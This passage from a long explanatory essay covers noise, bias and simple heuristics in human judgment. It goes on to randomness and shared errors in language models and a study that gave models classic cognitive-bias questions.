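G is the agreement between the clinician's formula and the best formula, R is how well the best formula predicts the diagnosis, and S is how well her own formula predicts her ratings. C is the agreement between the part of the diagnosis that the best formula misses and the part of her ratings that her own formula misses. The first product is the gain from applying her weights consistently. The second is the loss of any valid insight that does not fit a weighted sum. With Goldberg's average figures, the gain is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.072 and the loss is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046, which leaves about 0.03. Most of the gap to the best formula's 0.46 remains because the clinicians gave the scores the wrong weights, and a formula that copies those weights has the same error.

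The weights don't have to be exactly right, however. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) defends crude rules that put every fact on a common scale and add them up with equal weights. Suppose two unrelated facts matter, and the best formula gives one twice the weight of the other. A score that weights them equally has a correlation of (2 + 1) / (√5 × √2) = 0.95 with the best score, so little is lost. Even less is lost if the two facts tend to go together.

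Camerer retells Dawes's study of admissions to a psychology PhD programme. An equal-weight sum of test score, undergraduate grades and the quality of the undergraduate college correlated at 0.48 with later faculty ratings of how well the students were doing. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated at only 0.19, and a formula fitted to those ratings at 0.25. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the study included only students whom the committee had admitted and some of the same professors probably made both sets of ratings. Still, the pattern matches Goldberg's. Applying the committee's implied weights consistently improved predictions a little, and replacing them with equal weights improved predictions much more.

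Experts also know things that formulas leave out. According to Camerer's early analysis, only about 40% of what a formula fails to capture in an expert's judgments is noise. The expert would repeat the rest if she saw the case again, though it may have nothing to do with the outcome. In a 1990 study of managers who forecast product sales and coupon use, the part of their forecasts that a formula did not capture correlated at about 0.30 with the results, and averaging their forecasts with those of a statistical model was more accurate than using the model alone.

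### Kahneman's case for algorithms

Daniel Kahneman, whose work with Amos Tversky made cognitive biases famous, responded to Camerer at a 2017 conference on the economics of AI. In the published response, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019), he says that people have come to blame bias for every human error, and that he may be partly responsible. He thinks most errors are better seen as random noise. He notes that people respond differently when shown the same thing twice, and cites the finding that formulas fitted to clinicians' judgments predict better than the clinicians themselves.

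He therefore advises that "you should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." Even a poor algorithm may do better than a person because it has no noise. Where an algorithm cannot replace people, he recommends that they follow a fixed procedure, as an algorithm does. He also expects that a program could observe someone's choices and then choose better for her than she does herself.

Goldberg's data support a weaker conclusion. Removing noise from the typical clinician's judgments gained 0.03, while better weights gained another 0.13, and an error in the weights affects every case. The program that learns from a person's choices might also mistake a sensible change, such as the worker saving less when facing eviction, for noise and remove it.

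Kahneman ends with a story about a novelist who was planning a love triangle between two humans and a robot and asked him how the robot should differ. Kahneman suggested that it would reason better about statistics, have more emotional intelligence and be wiser. By wisdom he means breadth, or not taking too narrow a view of a decision, and he thinks a robot will have this once it has learned enough. But being free of noise does not guarantee breadth. The floor-area rule is perfectly consistent, yet it is a very narrow way to judge a building.

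### Judgment as overfitting

Camerer's chapter suggests overfitting as another reason experts go wrong. A machine learning system *overfits* when it learns accidental features of its training examples along with the real pattern, so it does very well on those examples and worse on new ones. Engineers guard against this by penalising complicated models, which pushes the system to ignore most of the available facts. Camerer suspects that people lack this safeguard and dislike discarding information.

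He illustrates this with a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, in which 8 clinical psychologists and 24 students read about a real man in four stages. After each stage they answered the same 25 questions about him, each with five possible answers. Their accuracy was 26% after the first few sentences and 28% after five more pages, barely above the 20% they would have got by guessing, while their confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Similarly, an overfitted model's score on its training examples keeps rising as it gets more variables, while its score on new cases stays flat or falls.

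Camerer also imagines a college admissions director who believes that musicians make good students. She admits the drummer of a punk band, who drops out. She then splits her rule into one for drummers and one for other musicians, instead of trusting it less. A colleague who sees the same failure makes an exception for punk bands. Both think they have learned something, but they now agree less than before. Each may be consistent from day to day, but an applicant's chances depend on which of them reads the file. Having the same person judge an application twice would not reveal this kind of noise.

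Kahneman agreed that software could mimic some human overconfidence, but he did not fully accept that human intelligence is usefully seen as a weak version of AI. He thought the processes behind human judgment are quite different from those that make software overconfident. Camerer proposes testing this by deliberately training a machine learning system badly on problems that people have also tried, then checking whether its mistakes look like theirs. Similar mistakes would not prove that the same process produced them. Either way, limiting the facts a judge may use and setting a fixed rule for how she uses them would reduce both overfitting and day-to-day noise.

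### Bias, information and noise in forecasting

The clinicians' results come from correlations, which cannot detect some kinds of bias. If every rating were too high by the same amount, the correlation would not change. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model that separates bias, noise and information. Their example is a person who must give the probability that two coin tosses both come up heads. If she has seen neither toss, she should always say 0.25. If she sees the first toss, she should say 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. The variation in her forecasts is then information, because it is related to the outcome. If she sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first, her forecasts vary just as much, but the variation is all noise. If she thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she starts from 0.36, which is a bias.

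They applied the model to a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants in the Good Judgment Project, one of the competing teams, gave probabilities for events such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for the European Union by the end of 2011. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and with or without a tutorial on probability. Each year it put the most accurate 2% into elite teams of "superforecasters". The main analysis covers forecasts made 30 days before each question closed, on between 87 and 191 questions, and scores them by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome.

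Credit for an improvement is hard to divide among the three parts because they interact. For example, more information helps little if someone's judgments are very noisy. Satopää and colleagues therefore calculate the gain from changing each part in turn, in all six possible orders, and average the results. The table shows how much of the comparison group's error each change removed.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
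|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial, people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Tutorial, people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork, without the tutorial | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teamwork, with the tutorial | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Reduced noise accounts for the largest part of every improvement, including about half of the superforecasters' advantage and nearly nine-tenths of the tutorial's benefit for people working alone. The tutorial was designed to reduce biases such as overconfidence and base rate neglect, but it barely changed bias as defined in the model. According to the model, removing all noise from the comparison groups would cut their error by about 50%, while removing all bias or providing perfect information would each cut it by about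 25%.

Superforecasters were less noisy than untrained individuals (0.28 against 1.02 on the model's scale), had nearly twice as much information (0.60 against 0.32, where 1 is omniscience), and mostly avoided the common bias toward expecting too much change. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe their success more to discipline than to unusually sharp readings of the news. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, a set of slides on the same research, Satopää adds that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who forecast the same questions with access to classified material. In the last ten days before a question closed, however, superforecasters pushed their forecasts too close to zero, perhaps because small gains on many near-certain questions help to win a tournament.

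These results are better evidence for Kahneman than Goldberg's are, but they have two weaknesses. The project chose superforecasters for their accuracy, and a very noisy forecaster was unlikely to qualify, so selection explains some of the difference. The comparisons of the tutorial and teams avoid this problem because the project assigned forecasters to them at random. The model also defines noise very broadly, as any variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. By this definition, a forecaster who always trusts a worthless newspaper column is noisy, even if he would give the same forecast every time. The definition also covers overconfidence, which many psychologists would call a bias. So the finding that noise matters most does not mean that making forecasters more consistent would remove half their errors.

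### Noise in language models

Goldberg's formulas always return the same number for the same scores, so Kahneman's claim that a program will be free of noise fits software of this kind. A language model instead assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word at each step, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the *temperature* (T) controls how random the draw is. Before drawing, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

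Suppose an insurer asks a model whether to investigate a claim, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. Two runs on the same claim will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "yes" becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84, and two runs disagree 26% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "yes" approaches 1. This removes the noise but improves accuracy only if "yes" is correct. If the claim was honest, the model's chance of answering correctly falls from 30% to zero.

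Even at a temperature of zero, a language model's output may vary. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent an open model the same request 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are, and the batch size slightly changes how the arithmetic rounds. Occasionally this changes which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and the rest of the text then differs too. When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out the same, whereas there is no known way to remove random error from human judgment like this.

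Variation caused by wording is harder to deal with. Two people may ask the same question in different words and get different answers, even if each wording always produces the same answer. Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that changes in a prompt's formatting alone, such as its spacing and punctuation, could shift the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an early and fairly small open model, by up to 76 percentage points. This is weak evidence of how large the problem is in current models, but it shows why a test that repeats one prompt many times can miss most of the noise.

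To measure both kinds of random error, a tester can put each question in several wordings and run each wording several times. Suppose a model replaces the surveyor. Its bias is 3 days, random draws add a standard deviation of 2 days, and differences in wording add a standard deviation of 3 days. A single answer has an expected squared error of 9 + 4 + 9 = 22. Averaging ten answers to one wording reduces only the error from random draws, leaving 9 + 0.4 + 9 = 18.4. Averaging one answer to each of ten wordings reduces both random errors, leaving 9 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 10.3. Most of what remains is bias, which more answers won't reduce.

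### Errors that copies share

Copies of a language model have identical internal settings, so they share the same learned errors. Running a hundred copies samples the same set of opinions a hundred times. By contrast, the average rating of Goldberg's 29 clinicians correlated with the diagnosis at 0.35, better than either the typical clinician or the formula fitted to that clinician's ratings, because one clinician's odd views about a score partly cancelled another's. Twenty-nine copies of a single clinician's formula would all have given the same answer. Averaging didn't correct mistakes that the clinicians shared, and Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that a formula fitted to several judges will keep their shared misconceptions.

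Errors may also overlap without being identical. If each of n judges has noise variance σ² and the errors of any two correlate at ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

For four surveyors with a variance of 16 and independent errors, this gives a variance of 4 for their average, as before. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the variance is 10, and even a thousand surveyors would not bring it below 8. Their bias of 3 still adds 9 to the mean squared error.

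An organisation could try to get round this by asking models from different companies. In a 2025 study, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. On four-option questions, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than a second independent opinion, and it may get weaker as models improve.

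If a hundred insurers all use the same model, a claimant it misjudges fails at every one of them, whereas a claimant misjudged by one insurer's human adjuster may do better at another insurer. But a systematic error is easier to correct than a random one once somebody has found it. A firm that compared a model's repair estimates with a few thousand finished jobs would find that they run 3 days too long and could subtract 3 days from each. The suicide prevention centre could not do the same, because it rarely learns what happened to its callers.

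## When bias improves judgment

The firm that subtracts 3 days from each of a model's estimates can do so because its finished jobs show that the model tends to overestimate. Starting instead with a learner that has no bias and relies only on examples would not work, because it could not predict anything about a case it had not already seen.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

Suppose mushrooms differ in only three ways. The cap is red or brown, the gills are white or dark, and the stem has a ring or doesn't. This makes eight kinds, and since each could be edible or poisonous, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which are edible. A forager learns that the red, white-gilled, ringed kind is poisonous and that the brown, white-gilled, ringed kind is edible. That leaves 2⁶ = 64 rules that fit her experience. Each of the six kinds she has not met is poisonous under 32 of those rules and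 edible under the other 32.

If she has no preference among the rules that fit, she has no idea about the next mushroom. If she assumes that a single feature decides the matter, it must be the cap, because the two kinds she knows differ in nothing else, and she can now predict all six. (With real mushrooms this assumption could kill her.)

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell concluded in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that a program without bias can classify only the cases it has already seen. He used "bias" to mean any reason to prefer one generalisation over another apart from its fit with the examples. Machine learning researchers now call this *inductive bias*, meaning the assumptions that let a learner go beyond the data. An inductive bias causes errors when its assumptions are false, but it is not in itself an error.

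The mathematician David Wolpert proved a more general result, the best known of the "no free lunch" theorems. Suppose all 64 rules are equally likely. Whatever the forager predicts, she will be right about three of the six untried kinds on average, and so will a rival who always predicts the opposite. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, extended this to every learner and every set of examples. For any two learners A and B,

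expected error on unseen cases (A) = expected error on unseen cases (B)

The equation holds under strict conditions. It averages over all possible problems, weighting each equally. It counts only cases outside the training examples, since a learner that memorizes those examples has an advantage on them. It also needs a suitable way of scoring errors, such as counting mistakes.

Engineers often choose between learning methods by *cross-validation*. They hide part of the data, train each method on the rest and keep the one that best predicts the hidden part. Wolpert imagines a scientist who keeps the worst one instead. The no free lunch theorems imply that she does as well as her colleagues when averaged over all possible problems, though this seems absurd. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert observes that no scientist would do this, and infers that scientists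 share an assumption about the world that nobody has yet stated mathematically.

Wolpert uses the uniform average as a tool, without claiming that all problems really are equally likely. He concludes that a learner does well to the extent that its assumptions match the problems it is used on. He also warns that knowing the real world is not uniform is not enough to determine which learner to use.

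In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure the complexity of a data set by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Nearly all possible data sets are patternless, so no program much shorter than the data can produce them. If a computer fills a file with random bits, the chance that any program at least 20 bits shorter could reproduce it is at most 2⁻¹⁹, or about one in 500,000. Yet most of the real data sets the researchers tried did have patterns, which let them greatly compress the labels. They also found that neural networks, the kind of system behind language models, lean towards simple patterns even outside the field they were designed for. Networks built for images still favoured correct labels over random ones when given tables of airline delays rearranged as pictures.

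A single learner that prefers simple explanations may therefore do well on many kinds of problem. This doesn't refute the theorem. Wolpert had already objected that earlier attempts to refute it by appealing to simplicity merely assumed that simple problems are more common. Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that this assumption is true of the data people collect.

Some readers have drawn a more sceptical conclusion from the theorem, that no learning method is better justified than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, reply that this conclusion assumes learning methods work from data alone. They argue that many standard methods also need a model, which the user has to supply for each application. The forager's model is her belief that one feature decides everything. We can then ask whether her method uses the data well given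 that belief, and separately whether what she knows about mushrooms justifies the belief.

### Bias, variance and the amount of data

The surveyor's random error in the previous section came from working more carefully on some days than on others. A learner's errors also vary with the examples it trains on, so two copies of the same program trained on different samples will reach different conclusions. The variance in the error formula includes this variation, which is usually larger for learners that can fit many patterns.

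Suppose a simple rule has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, for a total error of 5. A flexible model has no bias, but its variance after n examples is 30/n.

| Examples | Error of the simple rule | Error of the flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 30 | 5 | 1 |

The biased rule has lower error than the flexible model with fewer than six examples, the same error with six, and higher error with more. In practice, the rule's variance would also shrink as examples were added, but its bias would keep its error from falling below 4. If messier records doubled the flexible model's variance to 60/n and left the rule unchanged, the two would have equal error at twelve examples instead of six.

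In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) show that bias can improve temperature predictions. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More flexible curves fitted the samples better, but a moderately flexible curve best predicted the other days. They then invented a town whose true temperature curve they knew. A curve too simple to match the true one still predicted better than a very flexible curve that could have matched it exactly, because the flexible curve overfitted each sample.

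The word "bias" has a narrower meaning here than in psychology. A learner's statistical bias is the gap between the truth and the average of its conclusions over many samples. A cognitive bias may instead be a departure from some other standard, such as a rule of logic. So even though statistical bias can improve judgment, not every cognitive bias does. For example, someone who sits through a bad play because the ticket was expensive isn't simplifying the decision in a way that makes it more accurate.

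### Simple rules against statistical models

Gigerenzer, a psychologist, has spent much of his career arguing that people's mental shortcuts, or *heuristics*, are often better than the calculations they replace. One shortcut, tallying, is the equal-weight rule that Dawes defended. Another, take-the-best, bases the decision on a single fact. To judge which of two German cities is larger, a person might first ask whether either is the capital, since that is the most reliable clue. If neither is, she asks whether one has a team in the top football league. She stops at the first fact that separates the cities and ignores the rest.

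In 1999 Gigerenzer and two colleagues tested both shortcuts against *multiple regression*, the standard statistical method for finding the best weights. They used 20 data sets, with tasks such as judging which of two Chicago schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression and tallying used 7.7 facts on average, and take-the-best used 2.4. Collins reports the results in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics*, a review of the book that described the contest. When the methods were tested on the same cases used to fit them, regression was correct 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best only to 71%. Tallying also predicted better than regression. Experienced decision theorists had expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

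In a later test on city sizes, Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with more powerful methods, including a small neural network. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the methods trained on up to about 40% of the cities, but did worse when they trained on more. However, some of the test cities had also been used for training. When Brighton repeated the comparison and tested only on new cities, take-the-best did better than the other methods at every sample size.

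The best-known example is the "1/N" rule in finance, which splits money equally among investments. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out how to divide money among investments for the best balance of return and risk, but he used 1/N for his own retirement savings. Three economists later tested the rule against 14 optimising models on seven sets of investments, giving the models ten years of past prices to learn from. The rule ranked first of the fifteen on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another, and no model beat it consistently. Gelmini (2024) repeated the study and found that changing the length of the price history was not enough for the models to beat the rule systematically.

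These shortcuts predict better by reducing variance. An optimising model has to estimate how each investment moves with every other, and errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefit of optimising. Take-the-best also ignores how its facts overlap. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that accounts for the overlap and always fits known data better. The original predicted better in one artificial world but worse in another, where the facts were unrelated to one another. It predicted worse there even though it had no statistical bias.

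Other results are less favorable to the shortcuts. Collins notes that only two of the 20 data sets had more than 100 cases and that many had between 10 and 30, the range where flexible methods are weakest. Regression also used only whether each fact pointed up or down in the contest. When it could use the actual quantities, it tied with take-the-best at 76%. Bayesian networks, which represent how facts depend on each other, beat take-the-best by three points on new cases. A rule that picked its facts in random order did three points worse than regression, so a rule can ignore too much information. Tallying does best when the outcome is hard to predict, when there are no more than about ten cases for each fact, and when the facts overlap.

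The contests also compared procedures run on a computer. They show that someone who used take-the-best in the right setting would do well, but not how often people choose the right setting for it.

### Limits on computing

Even a learner with plenty of data may be unable to use it in time. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, argued from the 1950s that real agents have *bounded rationality*, because their time and powers of calculation are limited. He pointed to chess, where there is always a best move but no person or computer can find it by following every line of play to its end. He thought people therefore "satisfice", as when a house-hunter decides what would be good enough and takes the first house that meets that standard.

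Probability theory raises the same difficulty. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of n yes-or-no facts, so a computer checking a billion billion combinations a second would need about 40,000 years for 100 facts. Clever methods avoid most of this work when the facts depend on each other in a simple way, but they do not always help. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks, which represent how facts depend on each other, is "NP-hard" (Huggins 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*). A method that was fast for every network could also quickly solve a huge family of logical puzzles, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even finding approximate answers with a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard in general.

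The same two researchers later found a large exception. If none of the links between facts comes too close to certainty, a computer can quickly get a good approximation by sampling. To follow the laws of probability at reasonable speed, an agent therefore has to assume that its problem is one of these easier cases.

If perfect rationality is out of reach, it is a poor standard for judging people or machines. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, offer a replacement. They mention a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent could try to work out how much thinking each decision deserves, but that calculation also takes time and may be harder than the original decision. Their solution is to compare whole programs. For a machine M in an environment E, the *bounded-optimal* program is

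l* = the program l, among all those M can run, with the highest expected utility in E

Whether a shortcut is good depends on the hardware. Suppose a machine has 10 seconds to sort each parcel. One program reads only the postcode, takes 4 seconds and sorts 90% of parcels correctly. Another reads the whole address and would sort 98% correctly, but it takes 12 seconds, so on this machine it sorts nothing. The postcode program is the better design here, even though it missorts every parcel with a misprinted postcode. On a machine twice as fast, the full-address program takes 6 seconds and becomes the better choice.

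Russell and Subramanian proved that they could construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines. Nobody has a comparable proof for the human brain, and the idea that evolution or experience has brought it close to its optimum needs separate evidence.

### Anchoring as a way to save time

The most detailed evidence of this kind concerns anchoring. In the original experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the number and adjust, but stop too soon.

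In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and two others (2017) ask whether it might be sensible to stop adjusting an estimate while the first guess still influences it. In their model, a person starts from a first guess and considers small changes to it, and she is more likely to accept a change that makes the answer more plausible. After enough steps, her estimate no longer depends on the first guess. If she stops after a few steps, the first guess still affects her estimate, but it may already be close enough.

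A simplified version shows why she should stop early. Suppose her first guess is 50 points from the answer she would reach with unlimited thought, each adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and one point of error is as bad for her as the time one adjustment takes. The first adjustment removes 10 points of error. The eleventh removes 1.07, which is just worth the time, but the twelfth would remove only 0.86. She should therefore stop after eleven, when her estimate is 4.3 points from the answer, on the same side as her first guess. If that time mattered twice as much to her, she should stop after eight, 8.4 points away. An observer would see a systematic error in both cases, but the accuracy she would gain by continuing would not be worth the extra time.

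This account predicts that people adjust less when thinking is harder, and experiments have found that time pressure, mental load and alcohol all reduce adjustment. It also predicts that people adjust more when they are paid for accuracy. Payment does reduce the bias when people produce their own starting point, as when they estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest by starting from 100°C. It usually doesn't when the experimenter supplies the number, though Joseph Simmons and colleagues found in 2010 that it does help if people know in which direction to adjust. The model reproduces the difference between self-generated and supplied starting points. In separate experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found that people came close to the best trade-off between speed and accuracy.

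The account is less convincing about where people start, since a number from a wheel of fortune gives no information about the answer. Lieder and his co-authors reply that in ordinary life, someone who asks whether a quantity is above or below 65 usually has a reason for choosing 65. Stanovich and West's finding that anchoring has no correlation with cognitive ability is also hard to reconcile with a theory based on limited mental resources, though extra ability may not help much if people do not know which way to move from an arbitrary number. Even if stopping early is efficient for a judge with a long list of cases, a defendant may get a longer sentence because of a number the judge happened to hear.

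Other researchers have tried to extend this approach to many biases at once. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* (2026) presents anchoring and confirmation bias as giving too much weight to earlier beliefs, and base rate neglect as giving too much to new evidence. A theory that allows errors in both directions could explain almost any result after the event. Gigerenzer and Brighton make this criticism of "representativeness", which psychologists have used to explain both why gamblers expect a run of reds to end and why basketball fans expect a run of baskets to continue. The 2026 paper at least links each weighting to a type of task, which others can check. Lieder's model is easier to test because it must correctly predict the size of the bias when the penalty for taking time changes.

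### When the odds are unknown

All these arguments use probability theory as the ideal that shortcuts approximate. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King reject that ideal for much of life. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), they argue that people facing important decisions often cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone give them meaningful odds. Larson (2025) recommends their book in *The AI Enthusiast's Fantasy*, a critique of claims about human bias and machine intelligence. He accepts strict rules of rationality for "small world" problems such as poker, which have known rules and a clear best outcome, but he thinks Kahneman and Tversky were wrong to judge everyday reasoning by the same standard. If he is right, a machine that followed the rules of rationality perfectly would be very good at poker but might have no advantage in deciding whether to start a company.

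Defenders of probability theory answer that it never required known odds. Russell and Subramanian point out that a rational agent calculates expected utility from its own beliefs, so it doesn't have to be omniscient. A woman thinking of opening a restaurant can judge that she has a 30% chance of success without any table of statistics. The forecasting tournament in the previous section is evidence that such estimates can be informative, because its questions concerned one-off political events and some people were reliably better at forecasting them than others. De Finetti's geometric argument applies to her estimates too, whatever their source. And uncertainty about Linda, the woman in the conjunction problem, doesn't make her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

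The critics have a stronger case about outcomes that nobody has thought of. The restaurant owner could set aside a 10% probability for these. Suppose she gives success a value of 100 and a probability of 30%, and failure a value of −40 and a probability of 60%. Her expected utility is 30 − 24 + 0.1u = 6 + 0.1u, where u is the value of the outcomes she hasn't imagined, so the restaurant is worth opening if u is above −60. Defenders can say that she now knows exactly what her decision depends on, but critics can reply that she can't find out whether u is above −60, and that keeping some savings in reserve would help her more than the calculation. Tournament questions avoid this problem because each has stated outcomes and a closing date.

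### More data and faster machines

Someone who believes that unbiased machines will outperform people can accept most of this and still reply that shortcuts suit brains because brains have little time and few examples. A machine with more of both should need fewer shortcuts. In the table above, the flexible model becomes more accurate than the simple rule at the sixth example, and by the thirtieth its error is a fifth as large. Collins also finds parts of the case for simple rules dated now that data sets have grown and computing is cheap. A shortcut's success on 30 schools is no reason to expect people to beat a machine that has learned from millions of cases of the same kind.

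A machine cannot do without bias altogether. If mushrooms varied in 30 yes-or-no features, there would be over a billion kinds. A learner that had seen a million of them could not predict anything about the other 99.9% unless it assumed something about how they resemble the ones it knew. Larger neural networks still need such assumptions, which are called inductive biases. When Goldblum and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, they found that the larger and better ones had a stronger preference for simple number sequences. Even untrained networks showed some of this preference. These tests used one old family of models and artificial sequences, but they suggest that a stronger inductive bias can go along with greater capability.

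Some data is also impossible to obtain. The economists who tested the 1/N rule estimated that the optimising models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of prices to beat it with 25 investments, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Few of the companies would last that long. A faster computer cannot supply future prices, and data from a century ago may describe a market that no longer exists.

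Extra computing power helps less than one might expect on the hardest problems. If a program checks every combination of yes-or-no facts, each added fact doubles the work, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more facts in the same time, and one a million times faster only about twenty more. Better methods handle many more facts by assuming that most of them have little to do with each other. This assumption is also a bias, and it helps only when it is true.

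More examples reduce the variance but don't remove errors they all share, just as averaging didn't remove the surveyors' shared bias. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so they could pick up mistakes that people consistently make in the same way.

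## Human biases in language models

Researchers can test whether language models have picked up such mistakes by giving them questions that psychologists have given to people. They ask each question many times and sort the answers. An answer counts as rational if it matches what probability theory or expected utility theory recommends, and as human-like if it departs from that standard in the same way as most people's answers do. Any other answer goes into a separate group, since a model can also make mistakes that people don't.

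### A pair of bets

A pair of questions that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 shows how the method works. Suppose someone has given you $1,000, and you can either take another $500 for certain or accept a 50% chance of winning another $1,000. Most people take the $500. Now suppose the gift was $2,000, and you must either lose $500 for certain or accept a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people accept the gamble.

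| Gift | Total gain from the certain option | Total gain from the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000, equally likely |
| $2,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000, equally likely |

The two questions offer the same final outcomes. In both, for someone who already owns w, the certain option is worth u(w + 1,500) and the gamble is worth 0.5 × u(w + 1,000) + 0.5 × u(w + 2,000). Nobody who follows expected utility theory can therefore strictly prefer the certain option in one question and the gamble in the other. Switching also violates Buchak's theory, in which preferences likewise depend only on final outcomes and their probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky explained the switch by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand, and that each further dollar matters less than the one before. Losing $1,000 then feels less than twice as bad as losing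 $500, which makes the gamble more attractive than the certain loss.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models both questions in a single prompt, 100 times per model, and told them to treat the questions separately. They counted an answer as rational if the model took the certain option both times, as someone who dislikes risk would. They classed gambling both times as "other", although expected utility theory allows it for someone who enjoys risk. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro switched like people in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B took the certain option both times in all 100. Seeing both questions together gives a model a chance to notice that they match. Stanovich and West found that clever people mostly avoid the classic biases only when they get such a chance, so three of the four models failed a fairly easy version of the test.

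### Belief questions and preference questions

The pair was one of sixteen questions in the study. Six were *preference-based* and asked what the model would choose on matters such as risk, losses and waiting for money. The other ten were *belief-based* and either had correct answers in probability, statistics or logic, or tested whether the model's confidence matched the facts. They included questions on base rate neglect and anchoring, and the card task with A, D, 3 and 7. Bini and colleagues tested twelve models from four families: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. They took a large model, a smaller one of about the same generation and an older one from each family, all released between 2022 and 2024.

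The table shows, for the four large models, how many questions drew a human-like or a rational answer in most runs.

| Model | Human-like on preference questions (of 6) | Rational on belief questions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

As models improved within a family, their answers to preference questions became more human-like, while their answers to belief questions became more rational. Claude 2, the oldest Claude in the study, gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two belief questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Across all four families, a large newer model was 27 percentage points more likely than its predecessor to answer a preference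 question like a person, and 41 points more likely to answer a belief question rationally.

Size had a similar effect, though the evidence is weaker. Large models were 24 points more likely than small ones to be rational about beliefs and 33 points less likely to be rational about preferences. Their preference answers were also 22 points more human-like, but chance could explain that difference. The comparison also treats GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o came out a year later and scored slightly higher on a standard test of general knowledge. There were only six preference questions, so a couple of unusual ones could change the results.

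Most models gave the same answer to a question nearly every time. All four large models showed *ambiguity aversion* in 100 runs out of 100. This bias comes from an experiment with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the known urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. No single set of probabilities can justify this, because red and black in the unknown urn cannot both have a chance below 50%. So these models had little of the noise that Kahneman expected algorithms to remove, but they showed this bias every time.

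Avoiding the unknown urn may not be an error. Someone who distrusts the person who filled it has a reason to avoid it, and some decision theorists defend a general preference for known odds. The answers to the pair of bets are easier to call irrational, because a change of wording alone changes them. A model that becomes more human-like on preference questions has therefore moved away from expected utility theory, but it has not necessarily become worse at making decisions.

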